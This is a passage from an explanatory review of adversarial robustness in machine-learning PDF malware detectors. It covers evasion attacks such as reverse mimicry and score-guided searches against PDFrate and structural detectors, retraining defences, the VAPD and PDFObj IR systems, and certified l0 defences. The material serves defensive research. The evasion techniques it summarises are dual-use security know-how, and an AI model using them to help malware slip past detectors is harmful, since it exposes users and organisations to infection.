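
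Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack in file space by four constraints. Applied to PDFs, they look like this:

| Constraint | What it requires | For a PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can actually make the edits | The format allows new objects in an appended update |
| Preserved semantics | The file still does what it did before | The same malicious behaviour occurs in a sandbox |
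| Plausibility | The file looks genuine to a person who checks it | An analyst would accept it as an ordinary document |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The changes survive automatic cleaning | Added objects remain after a program strips unused ones |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define an altered file as preserving the original's semantics if it passes every test in a set. Xu and colleagues' sandbox is one such test.

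The constraints produce what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, extra changes that occur because the file has to remain valid. If *z* is the original file, *T* the edit and *x* = φ(*z*), the new vector is

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

where δ is the intended change and η the side effects. Suppose the intended change in the six-feature example is only to switch on `/Metadata/Type`, so δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The metadata object is a stream, and a stream needs a length, so η = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The intended l0 distance was 1 and the actual distance is 2. Side effects may raise the malice score or lower it, and in general nobody can calculate them in advance for every file. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) names the same difficulties, and concludes that only attacks on real files show the actual level of threat.

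One edit can even turn some features on and others off. In the harmless "Hello, World!" file from the first section, the page is listed under `/OpenAction/D`. If the opening action is removed, the only remaining route to the page is `/Pages/Kids`, so its size moves from `/OpenAction/D/MediaBox` to `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox`, and its font and contents move in the same way. If the detector records all these paths, more than a dozen features change, and many of them go from 0 to 1 although the edit only deleted something. "Additions only" can therefore mean either that objects are only added to the file or that features only change from 0 to 1.

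Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack in file space can exist only if there is also an attack in feature space, provided that the permitted feature changes include every change real edits can cause. A certificate relies on the contrapositive, that if no vector within the limit gets past the detector, then no file whose vector lies within the limit does either. It doesn't matter that some of those vectors belong to no real file. Side effects matter more, because they can push a seemingly small edit beyond the limit, where the certificate no longer applies.

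An attack in feature space guarantees one in file space only if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features in a valid file. This condition nearly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for PDFs, so a detector may be safer in practice than its certified accuracy suggests. The drawback is that the detector also has to classify as malicious feature vectors that no attack will ever produce. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as it doesn't increase the number of false alarms on benign files.

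Training without a proof depends on the two spaces in a different way. Tong and colleagues retrained several detectors on altered malware, either as altered vectors or as real altered files that still worked. When they altered vectors, they penalised each change by the square of its size, which for features of 0 or 1 is the same as penalising the l0 distance. They then ran Xu and colleagues' attack on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the share of files for which the attack failed:

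| Detector | Not retrained | Retrained on files | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 structural detector | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate features, not binary | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |

For the two structural detectors, retraining on altered feature vectors worked much less well than retraining on altered files. Much of the gap disappeared once the simulated attacker could not change the 7 or 8 conserved features. The comparison also favours retraining on files, because the test used the same attack as that retraining. Against a different attack, which only added features, most of the detectors retrained on files failed every time, while those in the last column withstood it completely. Tong and colleagues ran this second attack on feature vectors without building the files,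 but their results still suggest that a model of feature changes can be useful if it includes a few facts about what the malware needs.

### Four features or 1,195

Edits that are equally simple for an attacker can differ greatly in l0 distance. In Chen and colleagues' data, a change anywhere under `/Root/Metadata` alters at most 4 features, but a change under `/Root/Pages` can alter up to 1,195. (They give these figures as l1 distances, which are the same as l0 here.) A small edit to a page may alter only one or two features, but inserting a set of pages from a benign document can alter hundreds and is no harder than inserting metadata.

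No single limit suits both cases. A limit of 4 covers every change to the metadata but almost none of the changes to the pages. A limit of 1,195 covers all changes to the pages, but it also lets the attacker change any other set of 1,195 features, about a third of the 3,514. Suppose a malicious file contains 100 of the paths, about as many as the files from October 2012 contain. Removing all 100 and adding up to 1,095 others stays within the limit, so the attacker can reach the vector of every benign document with no more than 1,095 paths. A detector certified at this distance for that file would have to classify all those documents as malicious. In general, a certified radius must be smaller than the distance to the nearest vector that the detector classifies as benign.

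One alternative is to count groups of features instead of single ones. Chen and colleagues group features by subtree, which is everything below one entry of the root object. All changes under `/Metadata` together count as 1, as do all changes under `/Pages`. Their features fall into 42 such groups. For executable programs, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also alters features in groups, both in training and when classifying a file. It fixes the groups beforehand and suggests that learned groups might better reflect which features depend on each other. A grouped limit allows any combination of changes inside a group, so poorly chosen groups can allow too much or too little, as a plain l0 limit can.

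Another reply is to keep counting single features but give additions and removals separate budgets. A model might allow 100 features to appear and only 2 to disappear, which treats removal as riskier than addition but still possible. The two budgets also apply to groups of very different sizes. In a file with 100 of the 3,514 paths, 3,414 features could appear and only 100 could disappear. Separate budgets still do not make pages and metadata comparable, because inserting pages can use up a budget of 100 that no change to the metadata would exhaust.

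A third option is to measure changes to the file instead of the vector. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, and Huang and colleagues certify classifiers of raw bytes against a limited number of such edits. They point out that an l0 limit on bytes covers an attacker who overwrites content but not one who inserts or deletes it. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so the two versions may differ at almost every position even though the edit distance is 1. An l0 limit on structural paths avoids this problem because each path has a fixed place in the vector, with the value 0 if the path is absent.

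When edit distance is counted in bytes, inserting a long page is a far larger change than inserting a short script, regardless of what either does. Huang and colleagues therefore also allow larger units. In an executable program, for example, a whole machine instruction can count as one element, so replacing it is a single edit however many bytes it contains.

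## How have detectors without proofs fared against evasion?

Without a certificate, the only evidence of a detector's robustness is its record under attack, and PDF detectors have a long one. Maiorca and colleagues describe malicious PDFs as the most studied kind of infected file in evasion research. PDFs were the most dangerous infected files from 2010 to 2014, before Office documents overtook them, and researchers built many learning-based detectors in response. The format is also easy to modify, so test attacks take little effort.

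The tests differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the model, from nothing to every detail, and in whether the attacker has to produce a working file or only a feature vector. A detector can do well in one kind of test and badly in another.

### The attacks of 2013 to 2016

In an ordinary mimicry attack, the attacker gives a malicious file features of benign ones. In the reverse mimicry attack that Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto describe in *Looking at the Bag Is Not Enough to Find the Bomb* (2013), the attacker starts with a benign document and places harmful content inside it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector or query it, so the same files can be used to test any detector.

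Structural detectors struggle to catch reverse mimicry because the benign document keeps all its paths and gains only the few that the harmful content requires. If the document has 300 paths and the addition brings 5 more, the new vector is at an l0 distance of 5 from the original. It may be hundreds of features away from the malicious file that supplied the content, which would put it far outside any certified radius around that file.

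In *VAPD* (2025), Liu, Ming and colleagues repeated the attack on older detectors. PDFrate caught 14% of the altered files, and the 2013 structural detector caught none.

PDFrate's makers had put it online as a service that estimated how likely an uploaded file was to be malicious. In a 2014 case study, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov investigated how much an outsider would need to know to lower that estimate. They divided the attacker's knowledge into the features, the training data and the learning algorithm. An attacker may know much or little about each, which gives eight scenarios. They tested the four in which the attacker knows the features well, because they knew of no technique for the other four.

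These scenarios were realistic. PDFrate's makers had published 135 of its 202 features, and one of its training sets was available to researchers. The simulated attacker could only insert content that PDF viewers ignore. It could freely change about a sixth of the features and increase another sixth, but its control over these was imperfect because many features depend on each other. For example, lengthening one piece of text also changes the file size and the relative positions of other items.

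The test used 100 malicious files that PDFrate had originally scored at almost 100%. When the attacker knew only the features, the median score fell to about 33%. When the attacker also knew the algorithm and the training data, it fell only a little further, to about 28%, so keeping those two secret would have protected PDFrate very little.

The attacker in the 2016 study by Xu and colleagues knew less about the model but could see its score for every altered file. The automated search defeated PDFrate on every file. It also defeated the 2013 structural detector on most files, even after Tong and colleagues corrected a programming error in the study. Šrndić and Laskov had called their detector "reasonably resistant" to sophisticated attacks in 2013, based partly on the simulation that they later retracted.

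### Why retraining disappointed

One defence is to add evasive files to the training data, label them malicious, and retrain the detector. Smutz and Stavrou tried this with PDFrate in 2012. They assumed that an attacker would change a few of the most informative features, and adding a small number of files changed in this way to the training data stopped that attack. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this result in their case study, but the retrained detector's accuracy fell below 10% when they used a different attack from the one represented in the training data.

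The likely reason is that a classifier learns whatever distinguishes its training examples. If those examples all come from one attack, it can learn the traces of that attack instead of what makes the files harmful, and another attack leaves different traces. This may also explain part of the large gains Tong and colleagues got from retraining on altered files, since they tested with the same attack.

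Retraining can also cause many more false alarms, because some evasive files closely resemble benign ones. The highest figure for PDFs comes from a 2017 talk by Evans, Xu and Qi, whose retrained classifier wrongly flagged 85% of benign files, according to Liu and colleagues. The *VAPD* paper cites a similar case from Android, where retraining by Grosse and colleagues led to a false positive rate of 67%.

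Producing the training examples also takes a long time, because each altered file has to remain a working attack. In one study of Windows programs that Liu and colleagues cite, generating a single altered program took about 74 minutes on average (4,424 seconds). A follow-up study estimated that full training on its own dataset by this method would take up to 31 years.

The *VAPD* paper reports retraining PDFrate and the 2013 structural detector with 5,554 malicious files whose makers had tried to avoid antivirus signatures. PDFrate's detection of reverse mimicry rose from 14% to 87%. However, its false positive rate on a newer collection of files rose from 13% to 57%, and attacks on its feature vectors still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The structural detector still missed every reverse mimicry file, and its false positive rate on the older test files rose from 0.6% to 7.5%.

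Some of PDFrate's improvement may come from its false alarms. A reverse mimicry file is a benign document with malicious content added, so a detector that flags more than half of all benign documents could flag many of these files without recognising the malicious content.

### Conserved features and their price

Tong and colleagues improved retraining on feature vectors by keeping the conserved features, which the attack needs, unchanged. Suppose a malicious PDF relies on a script that runs when the file opens. If the altered training examples can lose the path to that script, some will describe harmless files, and the classifier will learn to flag harmless structures. Keeping the path fixed encourages the classifier to rely on the few features that stay the same in every altered version.

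This approach can mistake benign documents for malware because some have the same features. Forms and interactive documents also contain scripts, and a classifier that gives less weight to the rest of the document has less evidence that they are harmless. Liu and colleagues tested the released model, an SVM retrained with seven conserved features, and measured false positive rates of 4.96% on files from the Contagio collection and 12.59% on a newer collection. At the lower rate, the mail server from the first section would block about 49,600 of a million harmless PDFs, compared with 600 at Hidost's rate.

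The model still ranks files very well. Its area under the curve, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, was 99.84%. Many of the false alarms therefore depend on where the threshold is set. Raising it would reduce them but also make the detector easier to evade.

Under attack, the model did much better than the original structural detector. It still detected 94% of malicious files when an attacker with full knowledge of the model could change the features it uses, and 71% when the attacker could see only its scores and used them to guide a search. The 94% overstates the model's robustness, because an attacker with full knowledge could also have run that search.

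### VAPD: learning what benign files look like

The two main systems of 2025 come from overlapping teams at Wuhan University and Tulane University. The first, VAPD, needs no evasive training examples. It learns the normal structure of benign PDFs and treats any file that does not fit as suspicious.

Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Liu and colleagues represent each file by the same 3,514 binary paths that Chen and colleagues used. An encoder reduces these to 16 numbers, and a decoder uses the 16 numbers to produce a new vector of 3,514 values. If *x* is the original vector, *x′* the rebuilt one and *d* the number of features, the reconstruction error is

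error = (1/*d*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

The six-feature example from the previous section shows the idea. Suppose the autoencoder has learned from benign files that metadata is usually present and that opening scripts are rare. The figures here are invented:

| File | Original vector | Rebuilt vector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign document | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.005 |
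| Malicious file | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.32 |
| Malicious file with metadata added | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.11 |

The added metadata lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error but does not remove it, because the script is still unusual. An attacker has to make the whole file resemble one the autoencoder can rebuild.

VAPD uses a variational autoencoder. Instead of 16 fixed numbers, the encoder produces a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises the sum

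Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)² + ½ Σ (−1 + *μⱼ*² + *σⱼ*² − log *σⱼ*²)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises means far from 0 and spreads far from 1, which discourages the network from memorising individual files.

A second, smaller network takes the 16 means as input and outputs its own score, and VAPD combines the two scores into a verdict. Strictly, only the autoencoder was trained on benign files alone, though Liu and colleagues describe the system that way. They used malicious files to choose the error threshold, and a network like the second one normally needs labelled examples of both classes.

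On the Contagio test files, VAPD was 99.54% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.85%. On a newer collection of about 32,000 files, its accuracy was 97.96% and its false positive rate 2.92%. It also detected all 138 files from real campaigns by organised hacking groups, while PDFrate and the 2013 structural detector each detected about 65% of them. Training VAPD took four minutes, compared with 84 minutes for the certified detector of Chen and colleagues on the same machine.

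The researchers then tested VAPD against four attackers. The last three columns give the share of files that each detector still caught:

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | PDFrate | 2013 structural detector | VAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Feature vectors, without limit | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| Only the verdicts | Feature vectors | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The scores | Working files | 0% | 0% | 94% |
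| Nothing (reverse mimicry) | Working files | 14% | 0% | 89% |

In the last two tests, a sandbox confirmed that the altered files still behaved maliciously. The score-guided search started from 500 files and took four weeks across all the detectors. Chen and colleagues' detector, with 44% and 53%, did better than PDFrate but worse than VAPD in both tests.

VAPD does worst in the first row, where an attacker who knows the model and can change any feature defeats it on about nine files in ten. Many of the vectors in that test may not correspond to any working file, so the result doesn't prove that real attacks would succeed as often. But it shows that the model itself has weaknesses the other attacks failed to find.

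VAPD's autoencoder alone withstood the score-guided search on 98.2% of files and reverse mimicry on all of them, but it wrongly flagged 8.19% of benign files. The second network was more accurate on ordinary files but easy to evade. Combining the two reduced the false positive rate to 0.85% but also lowered the two robustness scores to 94% and 89%. VAPD therefore has the same trade-off between robustness and false alarms as the retrained detectors, although its results are much better.

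VAPD's robustness evidently depends on its choice of features as well as on reconstruction. A version rebuilt with binary PDFrate features was still 99.3% accurate on the Contagio test. But while the original version stopped every attack by an attacker who sees only verdicts, the same attacker failed on just 770 files against the rebuilt one. If the attack covered all 3,448 malicious files in the test set, it succeeded on about 78% of them.

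VAPD can also point to the suspicious part of a file. It records which objects each path passes through, so an analyst can trace the paths that VAPD rebuilds worst back to their objects. In 81.8% of files with known malicious objects, the seven most unusual paths led to at least one of those objects. The same record helps explain false alarms, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to complex benign documents. They also acknowledge that disguised keywords can cause the parser to extract the wrong features.

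### PDFObj IR: objects as text, references as a graph

VAPD kept the 2013 structural paths and changed the classifier. The other 2025 system, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the features as well. They argue that earlier defences failed because they relied on easily manipulated features, and they borrow a different representation from program analysis.

Their parser rewrites every object in an intermediate representation called PDFObj IR, which looks a little like assembly language. Each line has four fields: the object's number, the key, the type of value and the value itself. The page in the "Hello, World!" file from the first section would become:

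```
3-0, /Type, name, /Page
3-0, /Parent, ref, 2-0
3-0, /MediaBox, num_list, [0,0,612,792]
3-0, /Resources, dict, <Blank>
3-0, /Resources/Font, dict, <Blank>
3-0, /Resources/Font/F0, ref, 5-0
3-0, /Contents, ref, 4-0
```

The parser also repairs malformed files, for example by closing an unfinished string or adding an empty object where a reference points to one that doesn't exist. It processed every file in the study's two collections. Six established parsers each failed on between 238 and 5,971 of these files, and Poppler, which the 2013 structural detector uses, failed on 632.

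A language model then converts each object into a list of 512 numbers. It treats each line as a word made from the key and the type, such as `Parent_ref`, and each object as a sentence. It ignores the values, so the numbers reflect how the document stores a script but not the script's code. The best version uses the language model BERT. The researchers hid 15% of the words and trained BERT to predict them, and also trained it to predict whether one object in a pair refers to the other.

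The references form the object reference graph, with one node for each object and one link for each reference. A graph neural network classifies the whole graph. At each step, it updates the numbers *h* for an object *v* by adding those of the neighbouring objects *u*:

*h*ᵥ(new) = MLP((1 + ε) · *h*ᵥ + Σ *h*ᵤ)

MLP is a small neural network, and ε is a learned number that sets the weight of the object's own description. After two such steps, each object's description also reflects objects up to two references away. A stream that looks ordinary by itself can therefore look suspicious because an opening action leads to it.

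The BERT version was 99.93% accurate on the Contagio test files. Its false positive rate was 0.07%, or about two of the roughly 2,700 benign files. On a newer and more varied collection of about 45,000 files, it wrongly flagged 4.8% of the benign ones.

The researchers tested robustness with four attacks:

- An attacker with full knowledge of the model could add or remove links in the graph, up to 1,000 times. The detector still caught 98% of the files.
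- An attacker who saw only the scores could change links and add or delete objects in the graph. The detector caught 99%.
- Random noise in the numbers that describe the most connected objects had no effect on detection.
- Reverse mimicry, starting from 500 files, produced no successful evasion.

Only the fourth attack involved real files, so it is the strongest test of what an actual attacker could do, but it did not use the detector's responses. The researchers ran a score-guided search over working files against VAPD but not against PDFObj IR. In the full-knowledge test, the attacker could rearrange references but not rewrite objects. PDFObj IR's higher scores therefore don't establish that it is more robust than VAPD, because it faced easier attacks in both respects.

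The perfect score against reverse mimicry also depended on the language model's training data. The best version trained its language model on 65,000 files, which combined the Contagio files with the newer test collection. This stage used no labels, but the model had already processed documents like those in the later tests. When the language model was trained on only the 20,000 Contagio files, detection of reverse mimicry fell from 100% to 42%.

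Removing the graph had an even larger effect. When the researchers averaged the object descriptions and gave them to an ordinary neural network, accuracy on the Contagio test barely changed, at 99.92%, but detection of reverse mimicry fell from 100% to zero. A version with a commercial language model from OpenAI had the highest ordinary accuracy, 99.99%, but caught at most a third of the reverse mimicry files. One can evidently infer almost nothing about robustness from ordinary accuracy. The drops from 100% to zero also suggest that the attack files resemble each other, so a detector tends to catch or miss them as a group.

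More recently, researchers have also been looking for features that are harder to manipulate. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Dayton, replaces keywords with statistics of the bytes inside a PDF's streams, before and after decoding. It introduces 17 new features, designed with an attacker's possible responses in mind.

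### What a perfect score can show

If 500 independent attempts at an attack all fail, we can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed less than about 0.6% of the time on similar files. The estimate is weaker if the files resemble each other, as the reverse mimicry files probably do.

This reasoning applies only to the attack that produced the files. VAPD had a perfect score against an attacker who saw its verdicts but scored about 10% against one who knew the whole model. The researchers could not have predicted the second result from the first alone. The conserved-feature model missed more files from the attacker who knew less, so even a test against an attacker with full knowledge may not find the worst case. A stronger attack may exist for any of these detectors.

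## How do l0 certificates work, and what have they achieved for PDFs?

Most l0 certificates, which cover every possible change to a stated number of features, come from voting. The detector makes many altered copies of a file's feature vector, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who changes a few features can influence only some of the votes, so a large enough majority is safe. This technique is called randomised smoothing when the detector alters the copies at random. The model that classifies each copy, called the base classifier, can be of any type because the proof uses only its votes. Chen and colleagues instead certified their PDF detector by calculating an interval that must contain a neural network's score.

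Smoothing became popular in image research. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves an l2-distance guarantee for a classifier that adds Gaussian noise (small random shifts drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel. Such shifts make little sense for a feature that is either 0 or 1, so researchers looked for other ways to alter the copies.

### Hiding most of the features

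In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep *k* of the *d* features, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a marker that means "unknown". The malicious file in the earlier six-feature example had the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). If *k* is 2, one possible copy is (?, 1, ?, ?, 0, ?), which shows only that `/Pages/Count` is present and `/Metadata/Type` is absent.

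The encoding has to distinguish "unknown" from "absent", because if 0 stood for both, the base classifier could not tell a file without metadata from a copy with its metadata hidden. Levine and Feizi represented each image pixel's brightness *s* by the pair (*s*, 1 − *s*), with (0, 0) for a hidden pixel. For structural paths, the same scheme gives (1, 0) for present, (0, 1) for absent and (0, 0) for unknown. The base classifier trains on copies with the same number of hidden features, so it learns to work with so little information.

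The proof works by counting the votes an attacker could change. There are 15 ways to keep two of six features, and any one feature appears in five of the resulting copies. If an attacker changes that feature, the other ten copies and their votes stay the same. Suppose the base classifier labels 13 of the 15 copies malicious. The attacker can reverse at most five of those votes, which leaves at least eight, still a majority. With 12 malicious votes, only seven might remain, so there would be no certificate. Adding a metadata object changes two features, which affect nine copies between them, so even a unanimous vote could fall to six.

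For any number of features *d* and any number of altered features *ρ*, the largest share of votes that can change is

Δ = 1 − C(*d* − *ρ*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*)

C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*, and C(*d* − *ρ*, *k*) is the number of ways that avoid all the altered ones. The fraction is therefore the share of copies that the attacker can't affect. If a share *p* of all possible copies gets the vote "malicious", at least *p* − Δ still does after the attack, and the verdict is safe if

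*p* − Δ > ½

A real detector has too many possible copies to classify, so it classifies a random sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the winning class and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They then replaced the estimate with a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, and sampling more copies can make the chance of error as small as desired.

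Suppose a detector has 1,000 features and keeps 50 in each copy:

| Features changed | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | above 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.227 | above 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.403 | above 0.903 |
| 13 | 0.489 | above 0.989 |
| 14 | 0.515 | impossible |

No vote can certify more than 13 changes, because with 14 changed features, at least one appears in more than half of all possible copies. Using a small sample of copies can lower this limit. If 100 sampled copies all receive a "malicious" vote, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share of such votes is only about 0.97, which is enough to certify 12 changes but not 13.

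Keeping fewer features raises this limit but makes each copy harder to classify. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The median certified radius is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images have a certificate.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
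| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Ablation reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The most accurate version with a median radius of 7 pixels classified 78.3% of the images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the same type of network without ablation.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the version that keeps 45 pixels. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. The gap between the certified 8 and the measured 31 may exist because the proof is too cautious or because a better attack would need fewer pixels.

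### Flipping features at random

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) introduced another method at about the same time, which changes features at random instead of hiding them. Each feature keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to a different one, so a structural path may appear or disappear. The resulting copy doesn't show which values are genuine.

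The proof compares how often each kind of copy would arise from the original file and from the altered one, because it can no longer rely on some copies staying identical. Suppose every feature flips with probability 0.2, and the attacker changes one feature from 0 to 1. That feature is 0 in 80% of the original file's copies but in only 20% of the altered file's copies.

Now suppose the base classifier votes "malicious" on 95% of the original's copies. The worst case for the defender is that these votes depend as much as possible on the feature being 0. All the copies with a 0 then vote "malicious", which accounts for 80 of the 95 percentage points. The remaining 15 points come from copies with a 1, which are four times as common for the altered file. The altered file's share of malicious votes is therefore at least

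0.20 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.80

This is still a majority, so the verdict is safe against one change. The same is true for any original share above 0.875. By the same reasoning, two changes require a share above 0.969, and three require a share above 0.992. Unlike ablation, this method has no absolute limit on the number of changes it can certify, but the required share soon gets so close to 1 that few files reach it.

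Lee and colleagues call the certificate "tight" because no better guarantee is possible for someone who knows only the base classifier's share of the vote. An actual classifier is usually much better than the worst one with the same share. On a black-and-white version of MNIST, Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of one or two pixels, which gave the exact robust accuracy:

| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
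|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

At seven pixels, where an exhaustive search is no longer practical, certified accuracy was 9.7%.

Knowing more about the classifier can narrow this gap. For decision trees that use each feature at most once, Lee and colleagues calculated the worst change exactly. They tested such trees on molecules described by 1,024 binary features, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. These features resemble a list of structural paths much more than an image does. Changing one feature was always enough to push an ordinary tree's prediction to the wrong extreme, while smoothed trees were consistently more robust. The general certificate was very pessimistic here. Its bound on the predicted probability differed from the exact value by an average of 0.36 for one change and 0.40 for two.

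Levine and Feizi found larger median radii for ablation than Lee and colleagues had obtained, with 8 pixels compared with 4 on MNIST, and 16 compared with 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They explain that an ablated copy shows which pixels are genuine, so by their estimate it carries more than twice as much information about an ImageNet photograph as a randomly altered copy with a similar number of genuine pixels. But the advantage seems to depend on the data, as it disappeared in a later comparison on sparse binary features.

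### Separate limits for additions and removals

Binary feature vectors are often sparse, with many more zeros than ones. Consider a PDF with 100 of the 3,514 structural paths that Chen and colleagues used. If each feature flips with probability 0.2, a copy loses about 20 genuine paths and gains about 683 random ones, so about nine in ten of its paths are noise.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) avoids this by using one flip probability for zeros and another for ones. With 0.01 for zeros and 0.6 for ones, the same file would lose about 60 paths and gain about 34. The certificate then has separate radii for the number of features an attacker may add and the number they may remove. It is also much faster to calculate, because the amount of computation depends on the radii and not on the total number of features. For ImageNet, it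 gave the same certified accuracies as the method of Lee and colleagues, but took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

Their main test used a network of linked documents in which binary features describe each document, for example by the words it contains. The table shows the average certified radii:

| Method | Additions | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping every feature with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
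| Ablation, keeping 20% of features | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Flipping zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with 0.6 | 3.38 | 9.99 |
| Flipping zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with 0.8 | 4.94 | 12.65 |
| Never flipping zeros, flipping ones with probability 0.8 | 2.14 | 18.66 |

Treating zeros and ones separately helps against both additions and removals, but far more against removals. For PDFs, the larger gain would be more useful against additions, since an attacker can usually add objects more safely than remove them.

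The last row shows why additions are harder to certify. In that setting, copies only lose features, each with a probability of 0.8. If an attacker adds three features, all three disappear in 0.8³, or 51%, of the copies, and those copies could equally have come from the original file. With four additions, the figure falls to 41%, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee a majority. A high enough vote share can certify any number of removals, because every copy of a file with features removed could also be a copy of the original. The required share for *r* removals is 1 − 0.8^*r*/2, so ten removals need a share above 0.946, and 18 need one above 0.991.

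A detector can certify more additions only by discarding more of the file. If copies lose each feature with a probability of 0.95, the maximum number of additions it can certify rises to 13. Ablation that keeps 5% of 1,000 features has the same maximum, because both proofs rely on copies from which every altered feature has been removed.

### Giving each feature to one voter

Random copies require a lot of computation, and the resulting certificates always carry a small chance of error. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of l0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the randomness from the vote. Their method, feature partition aggregation, gives each of several models a fixed, separate share of the features. Each model trains and predicts using only its own features, so altering one feature can change at most one vote.

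Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by two, so the certified radius is half the lead, rounded down. If 81 models vote "malicious" and 20 vote "benign", the lead is 61 and the radius is 30. If an attacker alters 30 features, the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and altering one more could reverse it. This guarantee is certain because the detector counts all the votes instead of estimating them from a sample.

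The guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. An attacker who corrupts one feature in every training file can spoil only the model that uses that feature. If the attacker also changes that feature in the test file, the feature still counts only once towards the limit.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with an improved version of ablation by Jia and colleagues, which can require up to 100,000 copies for one certificate. Feature partition aggregation was up to 3,000 times faster, and its median radii were larger:

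| Data | Improved ablation | Feature partition aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13 |
| Weather | 1 | 4 |
| Ames | 1 | 3 |

The last two datasets are tables of mixed measurements, which have less redundancy than images. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a model can still recognise a digit from a small selection of them. But a column in a table may carry information that no other column does.

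Structural paths probably lie in between. With 101 models and 3,514 paths, each model would receive about 35 paths. `/OpenAction/JS` would go to one model, and the other 100 would classify the file without it. They could still use other signs of malware, since many paths tend to occur together. But a conserved feature, one that the attack needs, would never influence more than one vote.

Other researchers have tried to avoid large votes. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) say the voting methods need either heavy computation or complicated certification. Their classifier, Box-NN, builds its decision regions from boxes in feature space. Its l0 certificates were better than those of earlier methods across a wide range of settings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They also prove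 that a robust classifier exists when each class is concentrated in small regions that are far enough apart.

PDFs don't always meet that last condition. A reverse mimicry file may differ from the benign document it came from in only five features, so no method can certify the correct verdicts on both files against five changes.

### CertRob and RobCert

Gao and Yan (2024), in *CertRob*, applied randomised smoothing to PDF malware. According to *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, CertRob constrains the features during smoothing and uses Shapley values to decide which features to prioritise. It is designed to resist attacks on real files as well as on feature vectors. That description includes no certified radius, accuracy or false positive rate, so it can't be used to rank CertRob against the detectors in the previous section.

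A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to a verdict, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) point out that the usual ways of estimating these values have no security guarantee and are impractical for classifiers that vote on random subsets of features. They propose an attribution method for such classifiers. A certificate for a verdict therefore doesn't automatically certify an explanation of it.

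Gao and Yan's later paper with Gelenbe, RobCert (Information Sciences, 2026), deals with structure-aware evasion.

### What the vote could cover in a PDF

The table uses the ablation formula to roughly estimate the radii possible with structural paths, based on Chen and colleagues' 3,514 paths and a malicious file that contains 100 of them. The last column assumes a unanimous vote over all possible copies, so a real detector would do worse.

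| Paths kept in each copy | Share of all paths | Paths from the file still visible, on average | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1% | 1 | 68 |
| 176 | 5% | 5 | 13 |
| 351 | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 703 | 20% | 20 | 3 |

A radius of 13 would cover every change to the metadata, but not the insertion of many new kinds of page content, which can alter up to 1,195 features. Covering all of those would limit each copy to a single path, which is far too little to identify malware.

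Even at a radius of 13, the path to a malicious script is hidden in 95% of the copies, so the base classifier has to use other traces for most of its votes. This may work for ordinary malware if structural paths are as redundant as PDFrate's features, but only a test on PDFs could show how much accuracy a smoothed detector would lose.

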